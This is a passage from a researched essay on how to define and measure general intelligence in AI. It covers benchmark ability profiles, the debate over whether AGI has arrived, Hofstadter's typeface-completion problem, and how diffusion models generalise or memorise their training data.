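| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Learning from a few examples counts for very little here. Induction, or working out the rule behind some examples, is worth four points, and GPT-5 got two. Adaptation is worth one point, and GPT-5 got none. In a typical test of adaptation, people sort cards by a rule they must infer from being told whether each choice was right. A system could score nothing on both induction and adaptation and still get 95 out of 100. Another item asks the system to finish a sketch, but it is only part of the four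 points for visual working memory. Image generation has three points of its own, though the sample tasks ask for pictures from a written description.

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory matters more to the question of learning, because the model could use new information in its input but could not store it for later. Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. A model might learn a new alphabet from its prompt, for example, and be unable to use it the next day.

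A total score can hide this kind of gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the ten scores lets a high score in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero because it has a zero among its ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total can mislead, and recommend reporting all ten scores with it.

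The choice of abilities also affects the result. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, the human theory has 16 broad abilities, and the ten leave out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but uses five domains, including sensory and motor skill. Neither choice is wrong, but a model without a body will look more general under the ten abilities than under the five domains.

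The scores are also old. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores about 162. Nobody can convert that difference into points on the ten abilities, so GPT-5's profile is poor evidence about what current models lack.

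A deeper problem is that a test made for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Even a perfect profile would show only that a system covers many areas, not that it can handle cases unlike its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tell testers to rephrase questions or write similar new ones, to catch systems that trained on the tests. This guards against memorised answers, but probably not against practice on thousands of puzzles of the same kind.

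### Levels of performance

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler arrangement that grades how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that systems are compared with people who are skilled at each task. A system is "emerging" if it performs roughly as well as an unskilled person, "competent" if it at least matches the median skilled person, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled people. The tasks exclude physical work but include metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking and learning.

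A model that completed typefaces better than half of all type designers would be competent at this one task. To be a competent AGI, it would need similar results across a wide range of other work. Morris and colleagues deliberately judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so having thousands of typefaces in its training data would not count against the model.

According to Todd, the 2025 update of the paper still placed AI systems at "emerging AGI". This is more an informed judgement than a measurement. Morris and colleagues describe what a suitable set of tests would have to look like but do not supply one.

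### A common factor across benchmarks

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" in a statistical sense. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a common factor, g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

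Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. For 19 models he had complete scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. That combination accounted for 90% of the variation.

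Scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because newer models are better at almost everything. After Krakauer removed the upward trend from each benchmark, the common factor still accounted for 77% of the variance. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66%.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the share of variation that the factor accounted for, from 92% among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers specialising in different ways. The share was 64% for later models, but that figure comes from only four models on four of the benchmarks, and he says this is too few models to test.

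Krakauer has fairly strong evidence for a common factor but only weak evidence that it declined. With seven models and five benchmarks, chance alone can produce a large first component. When he shuffled the scores at random, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component above 58%. The figures for both periods are well above that, but he reports no direct test of the difference between them. His test for a turning point uses overlapping groups of models, which he acknowledges as a weakness. Rising scores could also explain the drop. The average rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach the maximum on a test, the remaining differences between them are smaller and tend to correlate less.

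Krakauer also argues that the common factor hides trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and programming. After he subtracted it, the ten correlations between tests averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But subtracting a factor that weights five tests almost equally produces an average of about −0.25 by itself, because the remainders have to cancel out. The pattern of individual pairs may still mean something. Arithmetic and advanced science, for instance, had a correlation of −0.80.

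A common factor would not show that models generalise well. It might reflect a shared ability, but models also learn from much the same internet text, and a model that has absorbed more of it would do better on all five benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general achievement" because they found plenty of acquired knowledge and little sign of the ability to reason about new problems. None of Krakauer's five main benchmarks was designed to test learning from a few examples, so his analysis cannot settle whether models generalise well.

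### Different verdicts on the same system

GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in the profile above. These results would support calling it generally intelligent if matching an educated adult on important mental tasks were enough, but it would fall 43 points short if it had to match the adult on all ten abilities.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. He judges it by several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. A definition based on performance can support the claim if the chosen tasks count as broad enough. DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency do not support it. Under a definition based on replacing human workers, the claim cannot be judged without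 evidence about jobs.

He argues that the phrase "well-educated adult" comes from a demanding standard, but the claim applies it to a selection of tasks. Anyone who picks the tasks after seeing what the systems can do can make the claim true. He concludes that more evidence about capabilities cannot settle the dispute until people agree on what to count.

This is persuasive, but Aguilera Briones chose and sorted the definitions alone, and he says that others still need to repeat the exercise. His evidence also comes from different systems. The ability profile is of GPT-5, while for learning efficiency he relies on a 2025 competition on Chollet's grid puzzles, in which the best entry solved 24%. That result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do.

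### Whether human-level intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-like general intelligence. (A different Chen wrote *On the universal definition of intelligence*.) They use a common definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the mental tasks a human can. They add that no individual human is perfect or can do everything, so nobody should demand either of a machine.

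As Erika Johnson reports for the University of California, they arrange the evidence in three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert work, including gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They consider the first two tiers met and think these are enough, because we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Completing an alphabet would count as further evidence in the second tier, whatever the system had seen in training.

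Their strongest argument is that we should judge machines the way we judge people. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer their intelligence from what they say and do. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a reason to treat machines differently. He argues that a large enough table of stored answers could carry on any typed conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that the answer came from a human brain, which Maudlin considers relevant evidence and not a bias.

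Maudlin's example, like Chollet's lookup table, shows that good answers alone don't prove intelligence, but it doesn't show that language models work like a table. In practice, no table could store an answer to every possible question, so a language model that answers new questions must be doing something else. How far this extends beyond its training data is still unknown.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we already know the mechanism behind a language model, statistical prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that this explains its behaviour without any need for intelligence. But knowing the mechanism in outline does not tell us which abilities it produces. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour fully in terms of nerve cells, we would hardly conclude that people had never been intelligent.

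In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus question test scores as evidence of general intelligence. Developers can train systems on benchmarks or similar material, and systems that do well on tests may do worse when conditions change slightly. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same output. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent experiment, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts where people held back for lack of evidence.

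The point about benchmarks is serious, because close variants of test items are hard to find in training data. The point about processes is less decisive, because the difference over news sources showed up in how confident the answers were, and a better test of behaviour could also have found it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, but Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on performance. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They describe AI's mathematical results as isolated proofs that mostly recombine known techniques, but AI systems have since solved much more famous problems.

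Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that the *Nature* article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. If controlling a body is one of the mental tasks that humans do, the definition already includes it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, objects more to the question than to the argument, and criticises the article for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they were the same.

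Critics say that language models learn inefficiently, because they need enormous amounts of data while children learn concepts from a few examples. Chen, Belkin and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but they may differ greatly in how well they would cope with a game they had never played, and Chollet's measure is about that difference. Slow learning matters less for a machine that can train on millions of games at once, provided the games exist, and more when a task is so new that there are only a few examples.

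## Does completing a style from a few samples take general intelligence?

In *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (1982), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter writes that a program to design typefaces "is not an impossibility", and that it would have to extend a few letters, perhaps only one, to a whole alphabet in the same style. People often credit him with the stronger claim that a program would need full general intelligence to handle the shapes of letters as flexibly as people do. They usually cite this essay, but it does not contain the claim. He comes closest to it when he compares letters with the law, where jurors apply the spirit of a rule by drawing on everything they have experienced. The essay was reprinted with a new postscript in his 1985 book *Metamagical Themas*, as Devroye notes in *Type Design Information Page*, and the stronger wording may come from there.

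It matters which claim we test, because a program could complete many styles and still be far less flexible with letters than a person.

### Knobs

Hofstadter was replying to Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who created Metafont, in which a designer describes each letter by a program with adjustable parameters. Hofstadter calls these parameters knobs. Knuth had printed Psalm 23 in a font that changes slightly with every character. He turned 28 knobs a little at a time to move from an old-fashioned typeface with serifs to a modern one without them. He also jokingly asked whether anybody really needs a font a quarter of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica, two very different typefaces.

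Hofstadter objected to the joke's assumption that a machine could blend any two typefaces. Every character in the psalm is a variation on a single typeface, Monotype Modern, because Knuth had built his knobs around it. Blending two existing typefaces requires knobs that fit both, so a machine that could blend any two would need one universal set of knobs for all typefaces.

Hofstadter argued that no such set of knobs exists, even for the capital A. The machine would have to be complete, so that it could produce every possible A, and consistent, so that it never produced anything else. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a program that prints every possible pattern of dots is complete, but it also prints K's and pictures of frogs. Achieving both is hard because people keep inventing variations that nobody had a knob for. Hofstadter's example is Shatter, a typeface that breaks the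 letters of Helvetica into pieces. Nobody describing Helvetica would think to include a shattering knob, though anyone could add one after seeing Shatter.

He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can prove every truth in its domain. He admits that the comparison is a metaphor and that he can't prove his claim about letters. He also applies the claim to people, since he thinks no finite being could produce all possible A's. That weakens producing every A as a test of intelligence, because every person would fail it too. According to *The meta problem notes*, the linguist Geoffrey Sampson thought letterforms could reasonably be treated as either a closed system, as Knuth did, or an open-ended one, depending on the purpose.

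Hofstadter wanted to replace knobs with what he calls roles. The crossbar, for example, is a role in letters such as t, f and e. Many shapes can fill it, and an unusual choice is a clue to the style. If the crossbar of a t slants upwards, the other letters should reflect this somehow, including those without a crossbar. A designer therefore has to work out what all a's have in common and, at the same time, what all the letters of one typeface have in common.

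### Letter Spirit

Hofstadter spent years trying to build a program of this kind, called Letter Spirit. In *Letter Spirit*, their plan for the program, Hofstadter and McGraw (1993) explain that they first hoped to design ordinary typefaces, but found this too hard and too full of details that had little to do with thinking. They switched to a grid of 21 points, three across and seven down. Each letter is made from some of the 56 possible short straight lines between neighbouring points.

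The grid leaves out curves and varying thickness, but it still allows 2^56 patterns, or about 72 quadrillion. Removing a single line can turn an e into a z, and adding another can turn the z into an a. By 1993, people had designed about 600 complete alphabets on the grid and drawn about 1,500 different versions of the letter a.

McGraw wrote the part of the program that recognises letters, and John Rehling wrote the first mostly complete version, according to the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *Letter Spirit* page. Rehling and Hofstadter describe how it works in *Letter Spirit*, a later paper with the same title. The user supplies a few seed letters. A module called the Examiner identifies each letter and the role each of its parts fills. Another module, the Adjudicator, then looks for features of style, which can be recurring shapes, rules such as a ban on diagonal lines,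 or roles filled in an abnormal way. The more letters a feature appears in, the more it tends to influence later drawings.

The program then picks a letter, usually one that still lacks a good version, and a third module, the Drafter, tries to draw it. It may adapt a whole letter, for instance by mirroring the b to get a d. It may also reuse a single part from another letter or build a part line by line. The Examiner scores the result as an instance of the letter, and the Adjudicator scores it as an instance of the style. The program keeps the new attempt if it is the best so far. Many of the Drafter's attempts are poor, and some are unrecognisable, so the quality of the alphabet depends on this loop of drafting and judging. The program makes many of its choices partly at random because the loop would be useless if every attempt came out the same.

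Rehling and Hofstadter tested the program on five alphabets that people had designed. Each time they gave it b, c, e, f and g and let it draw the other 21 letters, with up to 300 drafts, or about 14 per letter. All but about five of the 105 letters it produced were easy to recognise, and about 30% were identical to the human designer's own. With so many possible patterns this can't be luck, though some of the matches were probably easy, because d in a plain alphabet is b reversed and the program has that reversal built in.

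They judged the quality to be moderate. For example, one alphabet with otherwise short upstrokes got a tall d. They refused on principle to run a statistical comparison with human designers, because they thought it would mislead, so there is no independent measure of how well the program captured a style. There is an independent measure for the Examiner, which identified 93.5% of the letters in a large test set, compared with 84.0% for literate people with no special knowledge of typefaces.

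Letter Spirit could only design alphabets on its grid, which is fairly good evidence that completing a style, at least in this simplified form and at this quality, does not take general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about flexibility. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) points out that the program is hand-coded and does not learn how to make its analogies. Its builders also knew this kind of design unusually well, since Hofstadter had drawn most of the human-made alphabets himself, according to a page from Indiana University Bloomington. By Chollet's standard, much of the credit goes to the builders. Rehling and Hofstadter also say that the kinds of stylistic feature they programmed can describe many alphabets but not all those that people can invent, a limitation Hofstadter had already criticised in Knuth's knobs.

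### A character as a program for drawing it

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum studied a similar problem with handwriting in a 2015 *Science* paper. Their dataset, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Greek and one invented for the television series *Futurama*. Twenty people drew each character, and the dataset stores their pen movements as well as the pictures (*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, 2021).

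Lake and his co-authors called their model Bayesian program learning. It treats a character as a small program for drawing it, and assigns probabilities in three stages:

P(program, drawing, image) = P(program) × P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)

The program specifies the number of strokes, the simpler movements that make up each stroke, and how the strokes connect. For example, one stroke might begin at the end of another or halfway along it. The drawing is made by following the program once, with the small variations found in any handwriting, and the image is the resulting ink. The model learned from 30 alphabets what is common at each stage, such as which movements are frequent and how much people's drawings vary.

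The model infers, from a single picture of an unfamiliar character, a few programs that could plausibly have produced it. It can run one of these programs again with new variations to produce another example of the character. It tests whether a second picture shows the same character by checking how easily the same program could have produced that picture. It can also invent a character that looks as if it belongs to a given alphabet, by building a new program from strokes like those in the alphabet. This last task is fairly close to completing a typeface, except that nobody specifies which letter to draw.

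*Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019) describes the classification test. The researcher takes two drawings of each of 20 characters from alphabets outside the training set and sorts them into two piles, with one drawing of each character in each pile. The system has to match a given drawing from one pile with its partner in the other, so guessing succeeds one time in 20. In the 2015 experiments, the model was about as accurate as people and more accurate than the neural networks Lake and his co-authors compared it with. In the drawing tasks, human judges tried to tell the model's drawings from people's, and on average they did little better than chance.

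A system with knowledge of only pen strokes therefore matched people at learning a character from one example. Like Letter Spirit, it relied heavily on assumptions built in by its designers, in this case that characters consist of strokes and that strokes connect in certain ways. Those assumptions describe handwriting well but would not help the system learn to recognise a new kind of fruit.

### Progress since 2015

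In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed three years of other researchers' work with the collection. They found notable progress on classification, although many researchers had changed the procedure in ways that made the task easier. They found less progress on the other four tasks, which include drawing new examples and inventing characters. They concluded that recent systems were "still far from human-like concept learning", which they believed requires one model that can do many different tasks.

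Three years later, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022), in *OmniPrint*, described recent methods as almost perfect on Omniglot and offered a harder collection to replace it. The two verdicts are compatible. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* explains that most published work uses an easier version of the test, in which the 20 characters come from different alphabets and so look less alike. Sun and colleagues were also talking about classification, which a system can do perfectly without being able to draw anything.

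Requiring a single model to do every task is reasonable, and it rules out a network that only classifies pictures. But meeting this requirement takes far less than general intelligence, since the 2015 model addressed all five tasks by itself and worked only on characters.

Asking judges to spot the machine also has the practical drawback that the result does not show what is wrong with the drawings. Between 2022 and 2024, Victor Boutin, Thomas Serre and colleagues worked on this problem by scoring one-shot drawings in two ways. Recognisability is how often a classifier assigns a drawing to the right category, and diversity is how much the drawings of one category differ from each other and from the example. People score well on both, whereas a machine that copied the example would score well only on recognisability, and one that scribbled at random would score well only on diversity.

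In 2024, Boutin and colleagues concluded that the best diffusion models had almost closed the gap with people in one-shot drawing. They achieved this by constraining the compressed internal representation in which these models work. Other neural networks scored the drawings, so a drawing that looks odd to a person might still score well. The scores do detect copying, the easiest way to respond to a single example, but they do not measure how close a new drawing is to something in the training data.

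### From five alphabets to 220,000 fonts

Hofstadter and McGraw describe GridFont, a small neural network that other researchers built in 1991 to try Hofstadter's task after hearing about Letter Spirit. Its builders trained it on five complete grid alphabets and 14 letters of a sixth, then had it produce the remaining 12 letters. The results were mediocre, with odd extra jogs in the lines, and one letter was unrecognisable.

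Hofstadter and McGraw thought this happened because the network only associated patterns and didn't represent what makes a letter the letter it is. It also produced each letter in a single pass, with no way to check the result or let one letter influence the next. They wrote, "If concepts were merely statistical beasts, this might work", and added that concepts are not like that.

In *A Learned Representation for Scalable Vector Graphics*, Lopes, Ha and colleagues (2019) tried a statistical approach again at Google, with about 220,000 fonts compared with GridFont's five complete alphabets. The fonts contained 14 million characters, covering the digits and the capital and small letters. One part of their system compresses a picture of a character into 32 numbers. It also receives a label identifying the character, so the numbers can describe the style instead. A second part takes the 32 numbers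 and the label of any other character, and writes drawing commands such as "draw a line to this point". To complete a font from one letter, the system computes the 32 numbers for that letter and uses them to draw the other 61 characters.

This gave consistent and plausible fonts, although nothing in the training had required the same 32 numbers to represent the same style for different letters. Averaging the styles taken from five letters generally gave a more uniform font than using the style taken from one. Lopes and colleagues tested this on 19 fonts by feeding the generated characters back into the first part of the system and measuring how much their styles differed.

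Knuth needed 28 adjustable parameters, set by hand, to vary a single typeface. The 32 numbers here are also adjustable parameters, but the system learned them, and they cover a large share of the fonts in its collection. Lopes and colleagues could make a font bolder, more slanted or narrower by moving the numbers in a particular direction. They could also pass smoothly from one existing font to another, which Knuth had taken for granted in his joke. In 1982 Hofstadter thought that blending even two fairly similar typefaces would take great patience and ingenuity.

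However, the system did worst where he would have expected, generally on highly stylised characters, and did best on common styles. Lopes and colleagues had also removed every character that took more than 50 drawing commands, which presumably excluded many ornate typefaces. The fonts they show use the best of ten attempts at each character, so there was still a selection step like Letter Spirit's, but outside the network. They give the size of the test set in characters (1.4 million), and some of these may come from fonts whose other letters were in the training set, which would make those fonts easier to complete than unseen ones.

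A user can now give a general image generator, rather than a specialised font system, a picture of a few letters and ask for the rest. These generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, in which many kinds of lettering are common. As with large language models, it is hard to know how many typefaces in the training data closely resemble a given one.

### The case that Hofstadter was wrong

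Completing a style from a few samples doesn't take general intelligence, because systems without general intelligence can do it. Letter Spirit, the 2015 handwriting model and the 2019 font network can each take one or a few samples and produce more in the same style. All three are extremely narrow, and none of them could add two numbers or follow an instruction.

This refutes the claim in its simple form. It is consistent with the 1982 essay, which allowed that such a program was possible, and in a way Letter Spirit proved the essay right. But it counts against Hofstadter and McGraw's 1993 view that a program could not design well in a single pass, using statistics alone, without explicit concepts of letters and without judging its own work. The 2019 font network had no explicit concepts and did not judge its work, yet it completed real typefaces with curves and serifs, which Letter Spirit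 never attempted. GridFont's failure now seems due more to a shortage of examples and computing power than to a limit of statistical methods.

Defenders of Hofstadter might reply that the network has concepts, but learned them instead of receiving them from a programmer. They may be partly right, since its 32 numbers separate style from letter. But if so, concepts of the relevant kind can emerge from statistics, and Hofstadter and McGraw were wrong to treat concepts and statistics as opposites.

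### The case that training changes what success shows

The opposing argument is based on Chollet's point about prior knowledge. A network trained on 220,000 fonts already has most of what it needs to complete another one, so it uses a sample letter mainly to identify which familiar style to produce.

On this view, Hofstadter was right about what makes letters hard, and large-scale training avoids the difficulty. He emphasised unforeseen variations long before any network could complete a font, so he did not change his standard in response to the networks' success. The poor results on highly stylised characters are also what we would expect from a system that depends on having seen similar fonts.

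Hofstadter and McGraw's distinction between deep and shallow style supports this view. Shallow style covers features such as curves and stroke thickness. Deep style changes the idea behind a letter, for example by treating an x as a v on top of an upside-down v instead of as two crossing lines. The directions Lopes and colleagues demonstrated (bold, italic and condensed) are all near the shallow end. Their paper does not test whether the network can produce the counterpart of one letter's deep change in another letter.

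But human designers rely on prior knowledge too, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to start from nothing. A fairer argument would be that people cope better when a style is unlike anything they have seen, but none of the studies described here compared people with a font generator on such styles. The closest comparison is the 2015 handwriting tests, in which the machine matched people on unfamiliar alphabets. It had far less training material than the font network but much more help from its developers.

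Hofstadter himself has judged one attempt to copy his own style. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) recounts how ChatGPT was prompted to explain, in his voice, why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He dismissed the result as "vapid pablum", though he conceded that some of its sentences sounded convincing at first. This fits the idea that the system had copied the surface of a style and missed what lay behind it. However, this is only one text, from a model that is now several generations old, and he knew that a machine had written it. He has also revised his general opinion of such systems, as the title of an interview post, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, indicates.

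The two cases conflict less than they seem to. If narrow systems can complete a style, then completing one is poor evidence of general intelligence, whether the systems do it through training on thousands of fonts or through clever programming. The stronger claim, that matching people's full flexibility with letters takes general intelligence, remains open. Testing it would require a system that handles unforeseen styles as well as people do, and we would then have to ask what else that system could do. A general image generator or chatbot might match people's flexibility, but since such a system can do a great deal besides drawing letters, its success would not show that a narrow one could do the same.

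Hofstadter's essay contains a good idea for a harder test. He points out that designers have carried the spirit of Latin typefaces into Greek, Hebrew, Cyrillic and Japanese. The 2019 network could not attempt this because it has labels for only 62 characters, none of them Hebrew. A general image generator can attempt it, but its training data probably included typefaces that exist in several scripts. A researcher could avoid this problem by training a model on Latin letters in thousands of styles and Hebrew letters in a single plain one, then asking for Hebrew in one of the other styles. The model could produce a bold or slanted style by stretching the strokes of the plain Hebrew letters, but for a style like Shatter it would have to work out how to break Hebrew letters that were always whole in its training data.

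## Do image and video generators learn the rules behind their data?

A generator could complete an alphabet because it has learned a rule for making letters, or because its training data contain something close enough to adapt. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have trained small generators on pictures and videos they selected or simulated, so they know what each model has seen and, for simulated videos, the exact law the videos follow. These models can produce new items of a familiar sort and many new combinations of familiar parts, but they usually fail when a quantity such as speed is outside the range seen in training.

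### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to training pictures, in amounts from barely visible to overwhelming, and have a network estimate the original from the noisy version. They adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error of the estimates. This error is lowest when the network outputs the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is to be the original.

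The model needs this same average to generate pictures. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, give the connection as

∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

Here y is a noisy picture, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and E[x | y] is the average clean picture given y. The left side is the score, the direction in which a small change to y raises its probability fastest. The right side shows that this direction points from the noisy picture towards E[x | y], the estimate of the clean one. Generation starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in this direction while the noise level falls, until a clean picture remains.

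### Why a perfect model would only copy

A training set is finite. For a network that fits it perfectly, the only clean pictures that could lie behind a noisy one are the training pictures themselves, so the best estimate is

E[x | y] = Σ_i w_i x_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖y − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

where the x_i are the training pictures, the weights w_i add up to 1, and ‖y − x_i‖ is the distance between the noisy picture and a training picture.

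Suppose a training set has two single-pixel pictures, with values −1 and 1. For a noisy pixel of 0.2 and σ = 1, the weights are about 40% and 60%, and the estimate is 0.2. When σ falls to 0.3, the second picture gets 99% of the weight and the estimate is 0.98, so the pixel moves to 1 and stays there.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a positive feedback loop in which the closer the noisy picture comes to one training picture, the more weight that training picture gets, which brings the noisy picture closer still. A model that met its training objective perfectly would therefore only reproduce training pictures. Real models do produce new pictures, and this novelty must come from falling short of the objective. Most ways of falling short would produce nonsense, so researchers have tried to find out why these models produce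 sensible pictures.

### Separate training sets, the same faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on small photographs of faces. The two networks in a pair had no training pictures in common, and the training sets ranged from one picture to 100,000. Both networks then generated a picture from the same starting noise. With up to 100 training pictures, each network reproduced a picture from its own set. With 1,000, the results looked like distorted training pictures. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which did not resemble the pictures in either set.

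This is better evidence of generalisation than a good score on held-out pictures, because it shows that the output hardly depends on which faces the network saw in training. But 100,000 pictures are far too few to determine a distribution over all possible arrangements of pixels, so the network's design must supply much of the missing information. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks treat a picture as a sum of wave-like patterns that follow its edges and fill its smooth areas. The networks remove noise by shrinking the weak patterns, which works well for photographs. They partly did the same after training on artificial pictures for which this is not the best method, so the tendency can't come only from the data.

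However, two networks can agree and both be wrong. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as independence from the particular training set, and treat closeness to the true distribution separately. Their explanation may also hold only for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds more evidence for the wave-like patterns in convolutional models, but reports that transformers do not appear to produce them.

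Both sets of faces came from the same collection of celebrity photographs, so generating a new face is local generalisation on Chollet's scale. The case is convincing because the network had clearly not just stored its examples.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the novelty to two restrictions on convolutional networks, locality and shift-equivariance. Locality means that the change to a pixel depends only on nearby pixels. Shift-equivariance means that moving the input sideways or up and down moves the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies.

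They worked out the best estimate a network can make under these restrictions. In the formula above, the whole noisy picture determines one set of weights, but under the restrictions each pixel has its own. A pixel's weights depend on how closely the patch around it matches each patch of each training picture. Opposite corners of the picture can therefore move towards patches from different training pictures, which produces a mosaic whose pieces fit together locally.

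The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. An ideal model would produce only these two. With patches of three by three pixels, the restricted formula produces any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They adjusted only the patch size, which shrinks as generation proceeds, to match the network. Across two network designs and four image collections (handwritten digits, clothes, small photographs and faces), the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match.

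The formula reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. In the late stages of generation a patch is less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. On faces, the formula matched one of the two network designs better when it took patches only from the same position in the training pictures, which makes sense because eyes and mouths are always in roughly the same place in that collection.

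These networks can therefore produce a picture that resembles nothing in the training set through local generalisation alone. Producing a huge number of new pictures is not evidence that a network has learned a rule for how trousers work, and these networks had not learned one. The agreement between separately trained networks also fits this account, because two large collections of faces probably contain much the same patches.

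It is less certain how far the theory applies to the generators people use, most of which have attention layers that let every part of a picture influence every other part. Kamb and Ganguli tried their unchanged formula on a network with attention and got a median r² of 0.77 on 100 pictures, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies. The network often seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object, for example by separating out a foreground shape and smoothing the background. Their theory doesn't explain how attention does this, which is the question most relevant to whether large generators represent whole objects.

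### Copying takes longer to learn

The length of training also matters. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a network with four million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. They measured the quality of the generated pictures and the share that were copies. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

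Picture quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps for each picture in the set, which means about 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and about three million for 10,000. Developers who stop training between the two points get good pictures that are not copies. These figures imply that with fewer than about 330 pictures, copying would begin before quality peaked.

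Bonnaire and colleagues trained each network on its full training set at every step, so that every picture was used equally often whatever the size of the set. Copying still began later for larger sets, in proportion to their size, so the delay can't be due only to each picture being used less often. Their explanation is that the score has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular training pictures. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. Larger networks learned both parts sooner, by the same factor.

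If the training set is large enough, a network of a given size can't represent the jagged part, so it never copies, however long it trains. But a network's design alone doesn't determine whether it copies or generalises, since the same network can do one and then the other. Bonnaire and colleagues also cite studies in which well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, reproduced some of their training pictures. So an original picture from a large generator doesn't show that its next one will be original.

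### How often a part has to appear

Smoothness and patches explain how models generate new faces, but not why a model can draw a small blue triangle when its training data included no such picture. Okawa and colleagues, who saw this ability appear suddenly, also tested how it depends on the number of examples by varying the number of large blue circles in the training data from 0 to 300. With about ten, the model began to learn quickly how to change an object's colour. When they instead varied the number of large red triangles, the model learned to change an object's shape only after the number passed a threshold.

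In both cases, drawing new combinations took more examples than drawing the combination shown in the examples. Colour and shape also differed, so there is no general number of examples that makes a part available for recombination. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to large generators.

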